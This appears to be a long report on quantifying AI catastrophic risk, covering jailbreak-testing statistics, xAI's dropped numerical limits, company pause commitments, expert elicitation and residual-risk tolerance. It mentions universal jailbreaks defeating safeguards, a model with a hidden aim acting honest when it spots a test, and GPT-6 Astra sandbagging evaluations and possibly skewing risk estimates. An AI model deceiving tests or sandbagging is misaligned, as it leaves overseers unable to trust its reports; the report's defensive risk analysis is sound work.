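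The second kind of objective covers safeguards in deployment, such as filters, refusals and identity checks, and is the easiest to quantify today. Campos and colleagues suggest using the score on a test of jailbreak resistance, or the number of successful jailbreaks per month among real users. Anthropic wants filters at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", and wants its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes combined. It can check both comparisons without knowing the total number of attackers, but neither measures the remaining risk.

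The third kind applies to models that could cause serious harm on their own. A developer can no longer argue that such a model is too weak to be dangerous, so it needs evidence that the model won't do harm. Campos and colleagues call methods that provide this evidence assurance processes. Their example of an objective is the percentage of a neural network's components that researchers can reverse-engineer with a given accuracy. Nobody knows how to convert this percentage into a risk, because even if researchers understood 95% of the components, the dangerous behaviour could depend on the other 5%.

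Campos and colleagues reported that no method offered strong guarantees of this kind in early 2025. Stelling and colleagues later found that most companies' plans for loss of control described open research directions instead of safeguards. Anthropic now asks for a "strong argument" that a model won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. That argument might rest at first on what the model can't do, and later on monitoring, restricted access and evidence about the model's tendencies. Anthropic concedes that companies may differ greatly on what good risk assessment is. For now, a developer can set a meaningful percentage for deployment safeguards and an audited level for security, but for the third kind it must rely on an argument that outsiders judge.

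### How many tests a number needs

To check its 95% objective, the fictional developer hires testers to pose as criminals. Each trial is one complete attempt to get the model's help with the attack. If the safeguards fail in a share *q* of attempts, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is:

(1 − q)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 10%, the chance of 29 trials without a failure is 0.90²⁹, or 4.7%. A developer that sees no failures in 29 trials can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 10%, which meets the 90% requirement. Showing a failure rate below 5% takes 59 trials without a failure, since 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8%, and showing one below 1% takes 299. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives the approximate number of trials needed.

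These numbers apply only if the safeguards never fail during the test. If they fail once, the developer needs 93 trials instead of 59 to reach the same conclusion. Good safeguards can fail the test by bad luck. Safeguards that stop 97% of attempts have only a 17% chance of getting through 59 trials without a failure, and even safeguards that stop 99% have only a 55% chance. The developer should therefore plan a larger test that tolerates a few failures, or build safeguards much stronger than its objective requires. It must set the number of trials in advance, because if it keeps testing until it gets 59 trials in a row without a failure, it will eventually get them.

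If each trial takes a skilled person a week, 59 trials take more than a year of work. Automated tests take less work, but thousands of prompts may provide much less evidence than the same number of independent trials. Suppose a developer builds 1,000 prompts from 10 templates. If prompts from the same template nearly always succeed or fail together, the developer has closer to 10 independent trials than 1,000. Ten trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 26%.

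Real attackers undermine the independence assumption more seriously, because they learn from each refusal and share what works. AI Lab Watch points out that if a user can easily find a universal jailbreak, resistance to most other attacks doesn't matter, because the user can keep using the one that works. The failure rate then rises from a few percent to nearly 100%.

Suppose a universal jailbreak circulates for one month before the fictional developer closes it, and the safeguards stop 95% of attempts during the other eleven. The added risk for the year is 0.10 × (1/12 + 11/12 × 0.05), or about 0.013, which exceeds the tolerance. Even 19 unprotected days would use up all of it. The developer therefore needs a second objective, for how quickly it detects and closes a jailbreak, and it has to keep testing after release.

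METR's "thousands of hours" objective suits attackers who learn, because it measures how much effort safeguards withstand from testers who can build on their own failures. It doesn't give a percentage, though, so someone still has to estimate how many criminals would put in that much effort. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its misuse standard for known weapons, but says it can't make guarantees against "continually adaptive attackers". This is an honest position, because a result such as "95%, with 95% confidence" describes how the safeguards performed against the attacks in the test, and whether future attacks will resemble them is a matter of judgement.

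### xAI's numerical limits

xAI is the main example of a company that published numerical limits of this kind. xAI (2025) introduced two in its August framework, and xAI kept both in the December edition. A model could go into deployment only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in an internal biology and chemistry test, and only if its dishonesty rate on MASK was below 1 in 2. The company had developed the biology and chemistry test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

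Neither limit appears in the framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026, so, judging by the published text, they no longer apply. The company promises to keep risks at "acceptable" levels with "appropriate safety margins", but gives no number for either.

These limits were never based on a stated risk tolerance. The December framework defined a catastrophe but didn't specify what probability of one was acceptable. The Future of Life Institute also found that the August limits weren't tied to specific threat scenarios or safeguards. Under the formula above, stopping 19 out of 20 attempts is enough only if the unrestricted model would add at most 20 times the tolerated risk. xAI published neither quantity, so nobody could tell whether 1 in 20 was strict or lax. xAI also counted questions instead of attempted attacks, and AI Lab Watch noted that it didn't specify whether the limit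 applied to users who try to get around the safeguards.

The MASK limit was even weaker. The test compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers when asked neutrally. AI Lab Watch explains that a model that isn't lying may be evading the question. Grok 2, for example, lied in 63% of cases but was honest in only 14%. A model with a hidden aim could also behave honestly whenever a prompt looks like a test.

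xAI didn't always keep to the limits. A week after publishing the August framework, it announced the release of Grok Code Fast 1, whose dishonesty rate on MASK was 71.9%. The company argued that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and was meant for programming, but as AI Lab Watch observes, the framework made no exception for either.

Later results were better, though readers could check only one of the two limits. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) reports a dishonesty rate of 27% on a modified version of MASK, down from 43% for Grok 4. xAI gave no rate for the biology and chemistry limit, which was still in force, and wrote only that its filter refuses "almost all" direct requests. Results varied widely across its broader tests. Grok 4.20 answered at most 2% of harmful chat requests, even when users tried to get around the safeguards, but it complied with 30%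 of requests on AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out malicious tasks such as fraud.

AI Lab Watch called xAI's limits near-meaningless, so dropping them may have reduced safety only a little. But the limits let an outsider notice that Grok Code Fast 1 had broken a rule, and nobody can show that a model has breached a standard of "acceptable". xAI could have fixed the 1-in-20 limit by publishing each model's result, testing against determined attackers and explaining which risk tolerance the limit was meant to uphold.

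### When no safeguard is good enough

Suppose the fictional developer's best safeguards stop only 85% of attempts. The added risk is then 0.015, and the developer has to change one of the three quantities. It can delay the release while it improves the safeguards. It can limit what most users get, as in METR's example, where advanced cyber requests from unverified users may go to a weaker model. Or it can raise its tolerance to 0.015 and say so publicly. It shouldn't redefine "attempt" to bring the measured rate up to 95%.

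Withholding a model from the public doesn't help if the danger comes from theft, or from the model itself during development. Campos and colleagues would therefore pause development until the safeguards meet their objective. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated one of the firmest company promises about such pauses, which Anthropic has since withdrawn. The entries for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta below follow the Future of Life Institute's comparison.

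| Framework | If safeguards are inadequate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | No training or deployment of models capable of catastrophic harm |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | No promise to meet its industry-wide standards alone; some commitments depend on competitors |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Development halts at the Critical level |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, September 2025 | Suspends deployment until it has addressed the risk |
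| Meta, version 1.1, July 2025 (since replaced) | No release at the high level; development stops at the critical level |
| xAI, June 2026 | Develops or releases a model only if it judges the risk "acceptable" |

These promises are often less firm than they look. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like a pause, and don't make clear who has the final say. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some safeguards before a model reaches its thresholds. This is sensible and reduces the need for a pause, but it doesn't replace a rule for what to do when those safeguards fall short.

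Anthropic withdrew its promise in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, keeps the new approach of separating what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures alone, but it has also adopted commitments that apply when it can be confident that other developers are following the same standards.

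Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company pauses and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could then be less safe than if the careful company had continued. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. It also argues that changing the policy in advance is more honest than keeping a promise it expects to break.

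Critics think Anthropic broke a commitment. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some observers now consider companies' safety promises worthless, and asks why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep. The damage could extend beyond Anthropic, since GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes frameworks like Anthropic's as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Stelling and colleagues note that the California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. The fines may encourage vaguer promises, because a company that promises less is less likely to violate its framework.

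Anthropic is right that one company can't keep the total risk low by pausing alone. But every developer can claim that its rivals are more reckless. Clauses that let a company relax its safeguards when a competitor has weaker ones have the same problem. Anthropic's argument also applies much more to training than to release. A company that delays a release for a month loses revenue, but its researchers can keep studying the model.

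The fictional developer therefore makes two promises. If its tests don't support the 90% requirement, it will hold or restrict the release, whatever its competitors do. If it can't meet its security objective during training, it will stop training unless its board publishes the shortfall, an estimate of the resulting risk and its reasons for thinking a pause would make things worse. The exception still leaves room for self-serving arguments, but the developer can't use it without admitting it has missed its objective.

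## Expert estimates and the reasons behind them

The fictional developer assumed that a criminal group with the developer's unrestricted model, once inside a company's central systems, has a 0.1 chance of causing more than $500 million in damage. Such attacks are too rare to estimate this chance from past cases, and none so far involved this model, so the developer has to ask experts on these attacks for an estimate.

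Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for asking specialists for probabilities and how uncertain they are about them. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 specialists, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) think its use is growing partly to compensate for tests that don't measure real-world risk. They also warn that experts struggle to give estimates without test results or past incidents to start from. A developer that skips testing because it can ask experts will therefore get worse estimates from them.

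### Running an elicitation

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, cite research from many fields in which experience and peer recommendations did not predict how well people estimate uncertain quantities, so the most senior experts may not be the best choice. Someone can know a subject thoroughly and still be bad at applying that knowledge to a new situation or expressing it as a probability. Jackson and colleagues add that few people understand both the danger in question and AI. The fictional developer therefore recruits five people with different backgrounds: one who helps companies recover from attacks, one who tests corporate networks for weaknesses, an insurer, a researcher who studies criminal groups, and a specialist in testing AI models.

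The developer then has to define what the five experts are estimating. It asks them for the chance that an attack causes more than $500 million in damage, given that a criminal group has already reached the central systems and backups of a large company and can use the unrestricted model throughout. If it asked only how likely an AI-assisted attack is to succeed, each expert would interpret the question differently.

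All five experts receive the same evidence, which includes the scenario, the model's test results, reports on past attacks and the estimate of 0.05 for the same step without the model. People tend to stay close to any number they have just seen, so more information isn't always better. Hemming and colleagues provided past data only when it was public and necessary to make a question clear. The developer has to reveal the 0.05 because it wants to know how far the model raises that estimate. It withholds its own estimate of 0.1 and the value at which its safeguards would no longer be sufficient.

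Each expert now answers alone, giving a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. One might answer 0.04, 0.25 and 0.10, with 80% confidence. Hemming and colleagues chose this four-part question because earlier research had found that it reduces overconfidence. It also lets an analyst compare the ranges by widening or narrowing them all to the same level of confidence.

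The experts then see each other's estimates and reasons, without names. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used a similar procedure and kept scores anonymous in both rounds so that peer pressure wouldn't distort them. Next, the experts discuss the estimates to clear up misunderstandings and point out evidence that others have missed, and then each revises their estimate in private.

Estimates usually move closer together after experts discuss them. In the African biodiversity study *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, the standard error of the experts' scores fell after the discussion for 85% of the vertebrate scores and 88% of the plant scores. The experts may have come to understand the questions in the same way, or some may have given in to the majority, and readers can tell which only from the experts' reasons.

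### Four ways to reach one answer

The steps above broadly follow the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Other well-known methods differ mainly in how experts exchange views and how their estimates become a single answer.

| Method | How experts exchange views | How the estimates become one |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | In writing, through a facilitator who removes the names | Further rounds until the estimates converge |
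| IDEA | One discussion between two private rounds | A mathematical average |
| SHELF | A guided meeting after private judgements | The group agrees on one distribution |
| Cooke's classical model | Not essential to the method | An average weighted by each expert's test results |

RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A three-round study usually takes three to four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz (2026) in *Scalable Delphi*. In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, the group must agree on the distribution that an impartial observer might hold after hearing the whole discussion. Experts therefore have to work through their disagreements instead of leaving a formula to resolve them. However, a self-assured speaker may win the others over, even though more confident people are no more accurate on average, according to *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured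 groups*. IDEA avoids this problem by not requiring experts to agree.

Cooke's classical model, named after the statistician Roger Cooke, tests experts' accuracy before relying on their estimates. The experts answer calibration questions from their own field whose answers the organisers already know or soon will. For each question, an expert gives a low value that the true answer should fall below only 5% of the time, a middle value, and a high value that the true answer should exceed only 5% of the time. Over 20 questions, about two true answers should fall outside the expert's range. The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. If the misses are split evenly between too high and too low, and the other answers fall evenly on both sides of the middle value, an expert with 4 misses in 20 scores 0.62, and one with 12 misses scores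 about one in a million.

Each expert also gets a score for informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is:

weight = (accuracy × informativeness) / (sum of these products for all experts)

Accuracy scores can differ by a factor of a million while informativeness scores usually vary much less, so an expert gains little by giving overly narrow ranges. The World Health Organization study *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* also gave weight only to experts whose accuracy scores exceeded a minimum.

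### How accurate the methods are

Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA on 14 future measurements at the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a destructive starfish and the number of stranded turtles. They randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups, collected estimates before and after discussion, and compared them with the real values once those were known. A group's pooled estimate was almost always more accurate than the individuals' estimates, and discussion improved both.

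The largest set of results comes from Cooke's method. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) analysed 530 experts' answers to 580 calibration questions. Taking the median of the experts' combined distributions was 46% better than combining their individual medians with equal weights. Weighting the experts by performance as well raised the improvement to 65%. Most of the gain therefore came from using the experts' uncertainty, which a developer can do without testing the experts.

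Few experts prove well calibrated when tested. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* covers panels in four countries and counts an expert as accurate if they score above 0.05. Two experts in Britain, one in France, one in Italy and none in Spain met this threshold. Even so, the weighted combination of the experts' estimates was more accurate and more informative than the unweighted one in every country.

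Asking more experts does not reliably improve an estimate. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) finds that experts' single-number forecasts are occasionally wrong by enormous amounts. His simulations show that the average of such forecasts may never converge, however many are included. This matters most for quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers. A probability can't exceed 1, so one extreme answer distorts the average less.

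All of these tests used quantities that somebody eventually measured. Nobody can score an estimate of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and Jackson and colleagues regard this as a basic obstacle to validating AI risk models. An expert who is well calibrated on ordinary attacks may still be badly wrong about attacks with a new AI model. The developer can reduce this problem by choosing calibration questions close to the real one. According to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, the ideal question has an answer that is unknown now but expected later. For example, experts could predict how many novices will succeed with and without AI in an unfinished trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, and the results would show whose judgement deserves more weight.

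### What a usable rationale contains

A rationale is an expert's written reasons and evidence for an estimate. Suppose one of the five experts gives the final step a probability of 0.20 and writes, "The model is extremely capable and these attacks keep getting worse, so I would say one in five." A reader can't check this rationale or tell what would change the expert's mind, and it would support 0.10 or 0.40 equally well.

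A usable rationale has five parts. Here is a better one for the same number, again with fictional evidence:

| Part | Rationale for 0.20 |
|---|---|
| Evidence | In reports on 30 attacks that reached the central systems, intruders got back in during the recovery six times. Those outages lasted about three times as long as the others. |
| Causal reasoning | The damage depends mainly on how long the company is out of action. The model finds new ways in faster than defenders can close them, so more attackers will return. |
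| Conditions | The company has an ordinary security team and brings in outside help within two days. |
| Strongest counter-argument | Many companies disconnect everything while they rebuild, which would keep the attackers out. |
| What would change the estimate | It falls to 0.10 if the model rarely gets back in during exercises with active defenders. |

Another expert can now look up the 30 attacks or object that most companies call for help sooner. The developer can also use the last part to decide when to ask again. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the assumptions behind every number and the evidence for each assumption, and most of their workshop's participants wanted estimates updated when new evidence appears, not only on a fixed schedule. If the developer's next exercises include defenders, it will know that this estimate may need revising.

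All five parts also need specific content. For example, the counter-argument "Some companies may recover quickly" applies to every attack and doesn't indicate how far the estimate should fall.

### One expert in five says 0.20

After the discussion, the five experts give final estimates of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.20. With ten attempts a year and chances of 0.3 and 0.4 at the earlier steps, each estimate leads to a different risk:

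| Chance at the third step | Expected attacks per year | Added by the model | Added if safeguards stop 95% of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.060 | 0.040 | 0.0020 |
| 0.08 | 0.096 | 0.076 | 0.0038 |
| 0.10 (also the median) | 0.120 | 0.100 | 0.0050 |
| 0.11 (the mean) | 0.132 | 0.112 | 0.0056 |
| 0.12 | 0.144 | 0.124 | 0.0062 |
| 0.20 | 0.240 | 0.220 | 0.0110 |

The median is 0.10, as the developer had assumed, and would still be 0.10 if the highest estimate were 0.90. The mean is 0.11 and would rise to 0.25 in that case. As with any uncertain step, the mean is better for calculating expected attacks, provided the developer considers all five experts equally credible.

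The two averages are nearly the same, and both suggest that safeguards stopping 95% of attempts keep the added risk well below the limit of 0.01. If the expert who said 0.20 is right, those safeguards are insufficient. A developer that reported only 0.11 would leave out the one estimate that could change its decision.

Performance weights might help a little, but they would not explain the disagreement. If this expert did best on the calibration questions and received 40% of the weight, with 15% for each of the others, the combined estimate would be 0.13. If the expert fell below the minimum score and received no weight, the combined estimate would be 0.09.

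The experts' reasons explain why their estimates differ. The expert who gave 0.20 assumed that attackers can get back in after the company starts to rebuild. Suppose the other four, whose estimates average just under 0.09, all assumed that attackers lose access for good at that point. The panel has then in effect given two estimates, 0.20 if attackers can get back in and 0.09 if they can't. The developer can use exercises and incident reports to study how often they can. If the answer is about half the time, the estimate becomes 0.14, and the safeguards would leave an added risk of 0.0076. This is within the limit, but closer to it than the risk calculated from the panel's average. The developer will therefore keep the 0.20 and its rationale in its records, whichever estimate it finally uses.

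The opposite mistake is to adopt the highest estimate automatically. The expert who gave it may have misread the question, and if a developer always uses the maximum, adding experts can raise its estimate but never lower it.

### From benchmark scores to probabilities

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study on one step of a cyberattack. In the scenario, a criminal group has gained access to an S&P 500 company by deceiving an employee and now has to develop malware and get it working there. Forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without a language model at 25%. Murray and colleagues wanted to know how that chance would change if the group used increasingly capable models.

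Murray and colleagues described a model's ability using five hacking tasks from Cybench. The fastest human team needed seven minutes for the easiest and five and a half hours for the hardest. For each task, experts had to assume it was the hardest the model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read the material and write an estimate, five to discuss it, and two and a half to revise it. Of the twenty people invited, seven gave estimates for every task, and Murray and colleagues excluded the responses of two who had misunderstood the question.

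On average, the experts thought the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. For a model that could solve the hardest tasks, they expected a 40% to 65% chance. Models have since come much closer to solving those tasks.

The disagreement between the two discussion groups is more informative than these averages. Members of one group thought that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that solved hard technical problems would help them a great deal. Members of the other thought that real attacks are messier than the isolated puzzles in Cybench, and that few criminals know how to use a language model well. For the fourth task, final estimates were 55%, 60% and 60% in the first group, and 33% and 33% in the second. The mean of all five is 48%, but nobody gave an estimate between 33% and 55%.

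Part of this gap seems to come from the discussion. One member of the first group estimated 40% for this task, then moved to 55% after hearing the others, while the second group hardly changed. With so few people this may be chance, but it suggests that separate groups can each become more uniform without getting closer to the truth. The fictional developer would do better to have everyone read all the rationales before revising their estimates.

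Murray and colleagues conclude that the greatest uncertainty may be about which tests matter, so adding more puzzles to the benchmark wouldn't resolve it. They recommend tests that more closely resemble the real step, such as uplift studies. The experts also asked about details missing from the scenario: how well defended the company was, how long the attackers had, and whether the model could solve a task every time or only once.

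The published rationales vary a lot in quality. For the easiest task, one expert argued that existing models could already solve it, so if this helped attackers much, the effects should already be visible, which anyone can check against incident data. Another expert's estimate for the same task fell from 75% to 30% after the discussion, and the published table includes no reason for the change. The first estimate may have reflected a misreading, or a serious concern that the group talked the expert out of.

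Murray and colleagues' later study of nine attack scenarios gave experts more time. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited took part in the scenario on ransomware against small companies. They completed two rounds of estimates and, between them, an online workshop led by people with strong forecasting records. In each round, every expert estimated ten factors at five levels of AI ability, giving a range and a rationale for each of the 50 estimates, and work on this scale can take months.

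The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, so some outliers were about as confident as everyone else. One expert gave a value a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. Readers can't distinguish mistakes like these from considered opinions using the numbers alone.

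### Language models as experts

For their other scenarios, Murray and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security specialists, and one human expert reviewed the results. In the scenario that people had also estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%.

Lorenz and Fritz tested the idea more thoroughly by running a Delphi procedure with language models in every role, including the facilitator's. In one test, they hid an AI system's score on a hacking benchmark and asked a simulated panel to predict it from descriptions and scores of other systems. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 playing the experts, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average score of the other systems gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the names of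 the systems and benchmarks were removed, the panels' predictions were little better than noise, so the earlier predictions had relied on knowledge about the systems.

Estimating how often criminals would succeed is much harder than filling in a missing benchmark score. To test this harder task, Lorenz and Fritz repeated the malware pilot. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first human group's by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by almost 17. This shows only that GPT-5.1 agreed with one of two groups whose disagreement hasn't been resolved.

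Simulated experts are also less diverse than they look. Giving the same language model a different professional background changed its first estimates by 2.4 points on average, while giving the same background to a different model changed them by 4.8. After the simulated discussion, the difference between backgrounds fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. Five simulated experts based on one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five. The simulated experts' ranges were also unreliable, containing the true benchmark score in only 39% to 80% of cases.

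Lorenz and Fritz had a language model sort human and simulated rationales into 11 patterns of reasoning, such as starting from the baseline or pointing to technical limits. After they accounted for the panel and task each estimate came from, these patterns explained only about 2% of the remaining variation in the estimates. People and models can apparently use the same kinds of argument to support very different numbers, which is another reason to insist on specific evidence.

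Simulated panels are more useful for testing the questions. In the ransomware scenario, victims pay in 30% of successful attacks, and those who pay give $550,000 on average. Lorenz and Fritz wanted the panels to start from $550,000, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The simulated experts' written reasoning showed that the question was ambiguous, and clearer wording removed most of the difference between their estimates and the human ones. A developer could find such problems in an afternoon, before consulting human experts.

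Relying on simulated experts for the final number is harder to justify. Jackson and colleagues point out that using a language model to judge the danger of language models is circular, and worry that more capable models might skew their answers strategically. A model that can underperform in evaluations unnoticed, as GPT-6 Astra could, might also give low estimates of risk with plausible reasons.

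### Why a panel can be wrong together

Averaging works well when experts make different mistakes. If their errors are independent, five experts reduce the typical error by 55% and a hundred reduce it by 90%. But experts who read the same reports and go to the same conferences tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the formula

typical error of the average = typical error of one expert × √((1 + (n − 1) × 0.5) / n)

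gives a reduction of only 23% for five experts and 29% for a hundred. Beyond the first few, a developer gains more from an expert with a different background than from many similar ones.

Anchoring is one source of shared error. In the pilot, everyone started from the same 25% baseline, and experts saw the tasks in order of difficulty. Some said afterwards that this had inclined them to raise their estimate each time. The developer could present the tasks in random order, and check the baseline separately with people who don't take part in the main panel.

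Experts can also share a mistaken view of the field. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists about the future of AI, found that its median expert had underestimated AI progress. The method in this example gives some protection because experts estimate the harm from a model with known test results, not when such a model will arrive. But experts who underestimated AI's abilities may also underestimate what criminals will do with them. If experts have mostly erred in one direction, the safety margin should allow for that, and widening the range on both sides wouldn't be enough.

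The most serious problem is that the developer usually selects the experts. Even an honest developer can end up with a favourable panel, because it will naturally invite people it knows and some critics will refuse to take part. In the study of nine attack scenarios, 34 of the 43 people invited did not participate, so the panel's views could differ considerably from the field's. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that an organisation shouldn't audit a company to which it also provides services. The same principle supports letting an independent body choose the panel. The developer should also commit in advance to a method of combining estimates, since in the fictional example the choice of method alone moves the result from 0.09 to 0.13.

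### Nuclear safety and banking

Nuclear regulators have relied on expert judgement for decades. Lorenz and Fritz note that a US study of severe accidents at five nuclear plants, published in 1990, involved several hundred experts over several years. The study documented the experts' reasoning along with their numbers. Earthquake studies for nuclear sites have particularly demanding rules. In 1997, after two large studies produced very different estimates for the same American plants, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee published guidance on using experts. Under this guidance, a study should represent the full range of technically defensible views rather than seek a consensus. Those who run the study must document why they gave each view its weight, and independent reviewers examine the process and the result.

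Banking regulators had a worse experience. From the mid-2000s, international rules allowed large banks to use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed for operational risk. The models had to include scenarios written by experts, because the largest losses were too rare to estimate from data alone. In 2016, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision proposed withdrawing this approach, and confirmed the decision in 2017. It had found the approach too complex, and the banks' methods so varied that nobody could compare the results. The replacement is a standard formula based mainly on a bank's income and past losses.

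A frontier AI developer is in much the same position as those banks. A lower estimate saves it money, it chooses the experts, and outsiders can't easily compare its result with a competitor's. But it can't use the regulators' solution, because AI has no long record of losses on which to base a formula. This leaves the nuclear approach, which depends on outside reviewers as much as on written reasons. The fictional developer therefore asks an independent institute to choose its next panel. Before deciding on the release, the developer also gives the institute all five rationales, including the one for 0.20.

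## Judging whether residual risk is within tolerance

The fictional developer's safeguards stop 95% of attempts, and its central estimate of the remaining risk is 0.005 added attacks per year. That is half the limit of 0.01, but the estimate rests on many assumptions, and the developer has to decide whether they are good enough to justify a release.

The developer needs to support the claim that, with the safeguards in place, all its models together add at most 0.01 expected cyberattacks per year that cost more than $500 million. The baseline is a world in which attackers have only the tools available on 1 January 2026. We assume for now that the criminal group's attack on a large company accounts for nearly all of the risk on the developer's list.

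### What has to be true

The claim depends on five premises, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

| Premise | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| The scenarios cover most of the risk | Nearly all recent incidents fit a listed scenario, and outsiders who search without a fixed list find little to add |
| The estimates for the steps are sound | Written rationales that other specialists have checked, from experts who did well on calibration questions |
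| The capability tests don't underestimate the model | Testers who try as hard as a determined attacker would, and separate evidence that the model didn't hold back |
| The safeguards perform as measured | Enough independent trials, and proof that the safeguards run wherever anyone uses the model |
| Conditions stay as assumed | Continuing counts of attempts, jailbreaks and thefts, each with a value at which the developer reassesses |

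Strong evidence for one premise can't make up for weak evidence for another. For example, more jailbreak tests would reveal nothing about a scenario that nobody listed. The developer can test its safeguards before release, but it can check the last premise only by watching what happens afterwards.

### Which number to compare with the limit

The five experts disagreed about the last step of the attack, so the developer has five estimates of the added risk, from 0.002 to 0.011. Suppose it treats them as equally likely to be right. It can summarise them with the median, the mean or a figure nearer the top of the range, such as the 95th percentile. The true risk has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th percentile, which with only five estimates is the highest one. Banks also use the average of the worst cases, called conditional value at risk, which Ziosi and colleagues list among the standard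 ways to measure risk.

The table compares each summary with the full limit and with the 0.008 that remains after the developer reserves a fifth for unforeseen scenarios.

| Summary | Added attacks per year | Within 0.01? | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.0050 | Yes | Yes |
| Mean | 0.0056 | Yes | Yes |
| Average of the two highest | 0.0086 | Yes | No |
| 95th percentile | 0.0110 | No | No |

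The same evidence can therefore support the conclusion that risk is within tolerance or that it is not, depending on how the evidence is summarized. A developer that chooses the summary after seeing the results can nearly always find one that puts the risk within tolerance.

The median is the weakest choice because it stays the same however high the top estimate is. The mean fits the tolerance best because the tolerance limits the expected number of attacks, which is a mean.

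The main reason to use the 95th percentile is that it encourages developers to gather evidence, which usually narrows the range of estimates and lowers its upper end. Under a rule based on the mean, a developer that knows very little can pass as easily as one that has studied the danger for years. But a percentile rule ignores how large the harm could be beyond the percentile. If a model had a 4% chance of adding one attack every year and a 96% chance of adding none, the 95th percentile would be zero, while the mean would be 0.04 attacks a year, four times the limit.

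Each rule catches cases that the other misses, so the fictional developer uses both and writes them down before consulting the experts. The mean must be at most 0.008. If the 95th percentile is above 0.01, the developer must strengthen the safeguards or obtain better evidence before releasing the model to everyone, or else restrict access. The second rule doesn't forbid release outright, because if it did, a single expert who misread the question could block any release.

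A percentile rule also has to apply to the total. If three inputs are independent and equally uncertain, and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, multiplying their 95th percentiles gives roughly the 99.8th percentile of the product. A developer that is cautious at every step can end up with a far more cautious total than it intended, without knowing by how much.

The fictional estimate already contains some caution of this kind. If the developer verified its 95% objective with 59 trials and no failures, the 5% failure rate is an upper bound, and a statistician with no prior view of the rate would expect about 1.6%. At that rate, even the highest expert estimate would leave an added risk of 0.0036. The developer doesn't lower its risk estimate to reflect this, because real attackers will try things that its testers didn't, but it should report the margin.

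None of these figures is precise enough to justify a second significant digit. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can hide uncertainty and look more precise than it is. "About 0.005, and possibly as high as 0.011" is a better summary of what the developer knows than any one number in the table.

### Which inputs could change the verdict

Sensitivity analysis means varying the inputs of a calculation to see how much the result changes. To judge whether risk is within tolerance, it is most useful to calculate how wrong each input would have to be to change the verdict. In this example, the developer varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values. The plausible ranges are fictional.

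| Input | Value used | Value at which the added risk reaches 0.01 | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 10 | 20 | 5 to 23 |
| Chance of breaking in | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Chance of then reaching the central systems | 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Chance of then causing over $500 million in damage | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.20 |
| Share of attempts that get past the safeguards | 5% | 10% | Up to 5% in tests, or 13% in a year with a month-long universal jailbreak |

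The developer should look for better evidence on the number of attempts, the last step of the attack and the safeguards, because plausible values for any one of these can put the risk over the limit. The first two steps can't change the verdict by themselves, so another study of how criminals break in wouldn't be worth the money.

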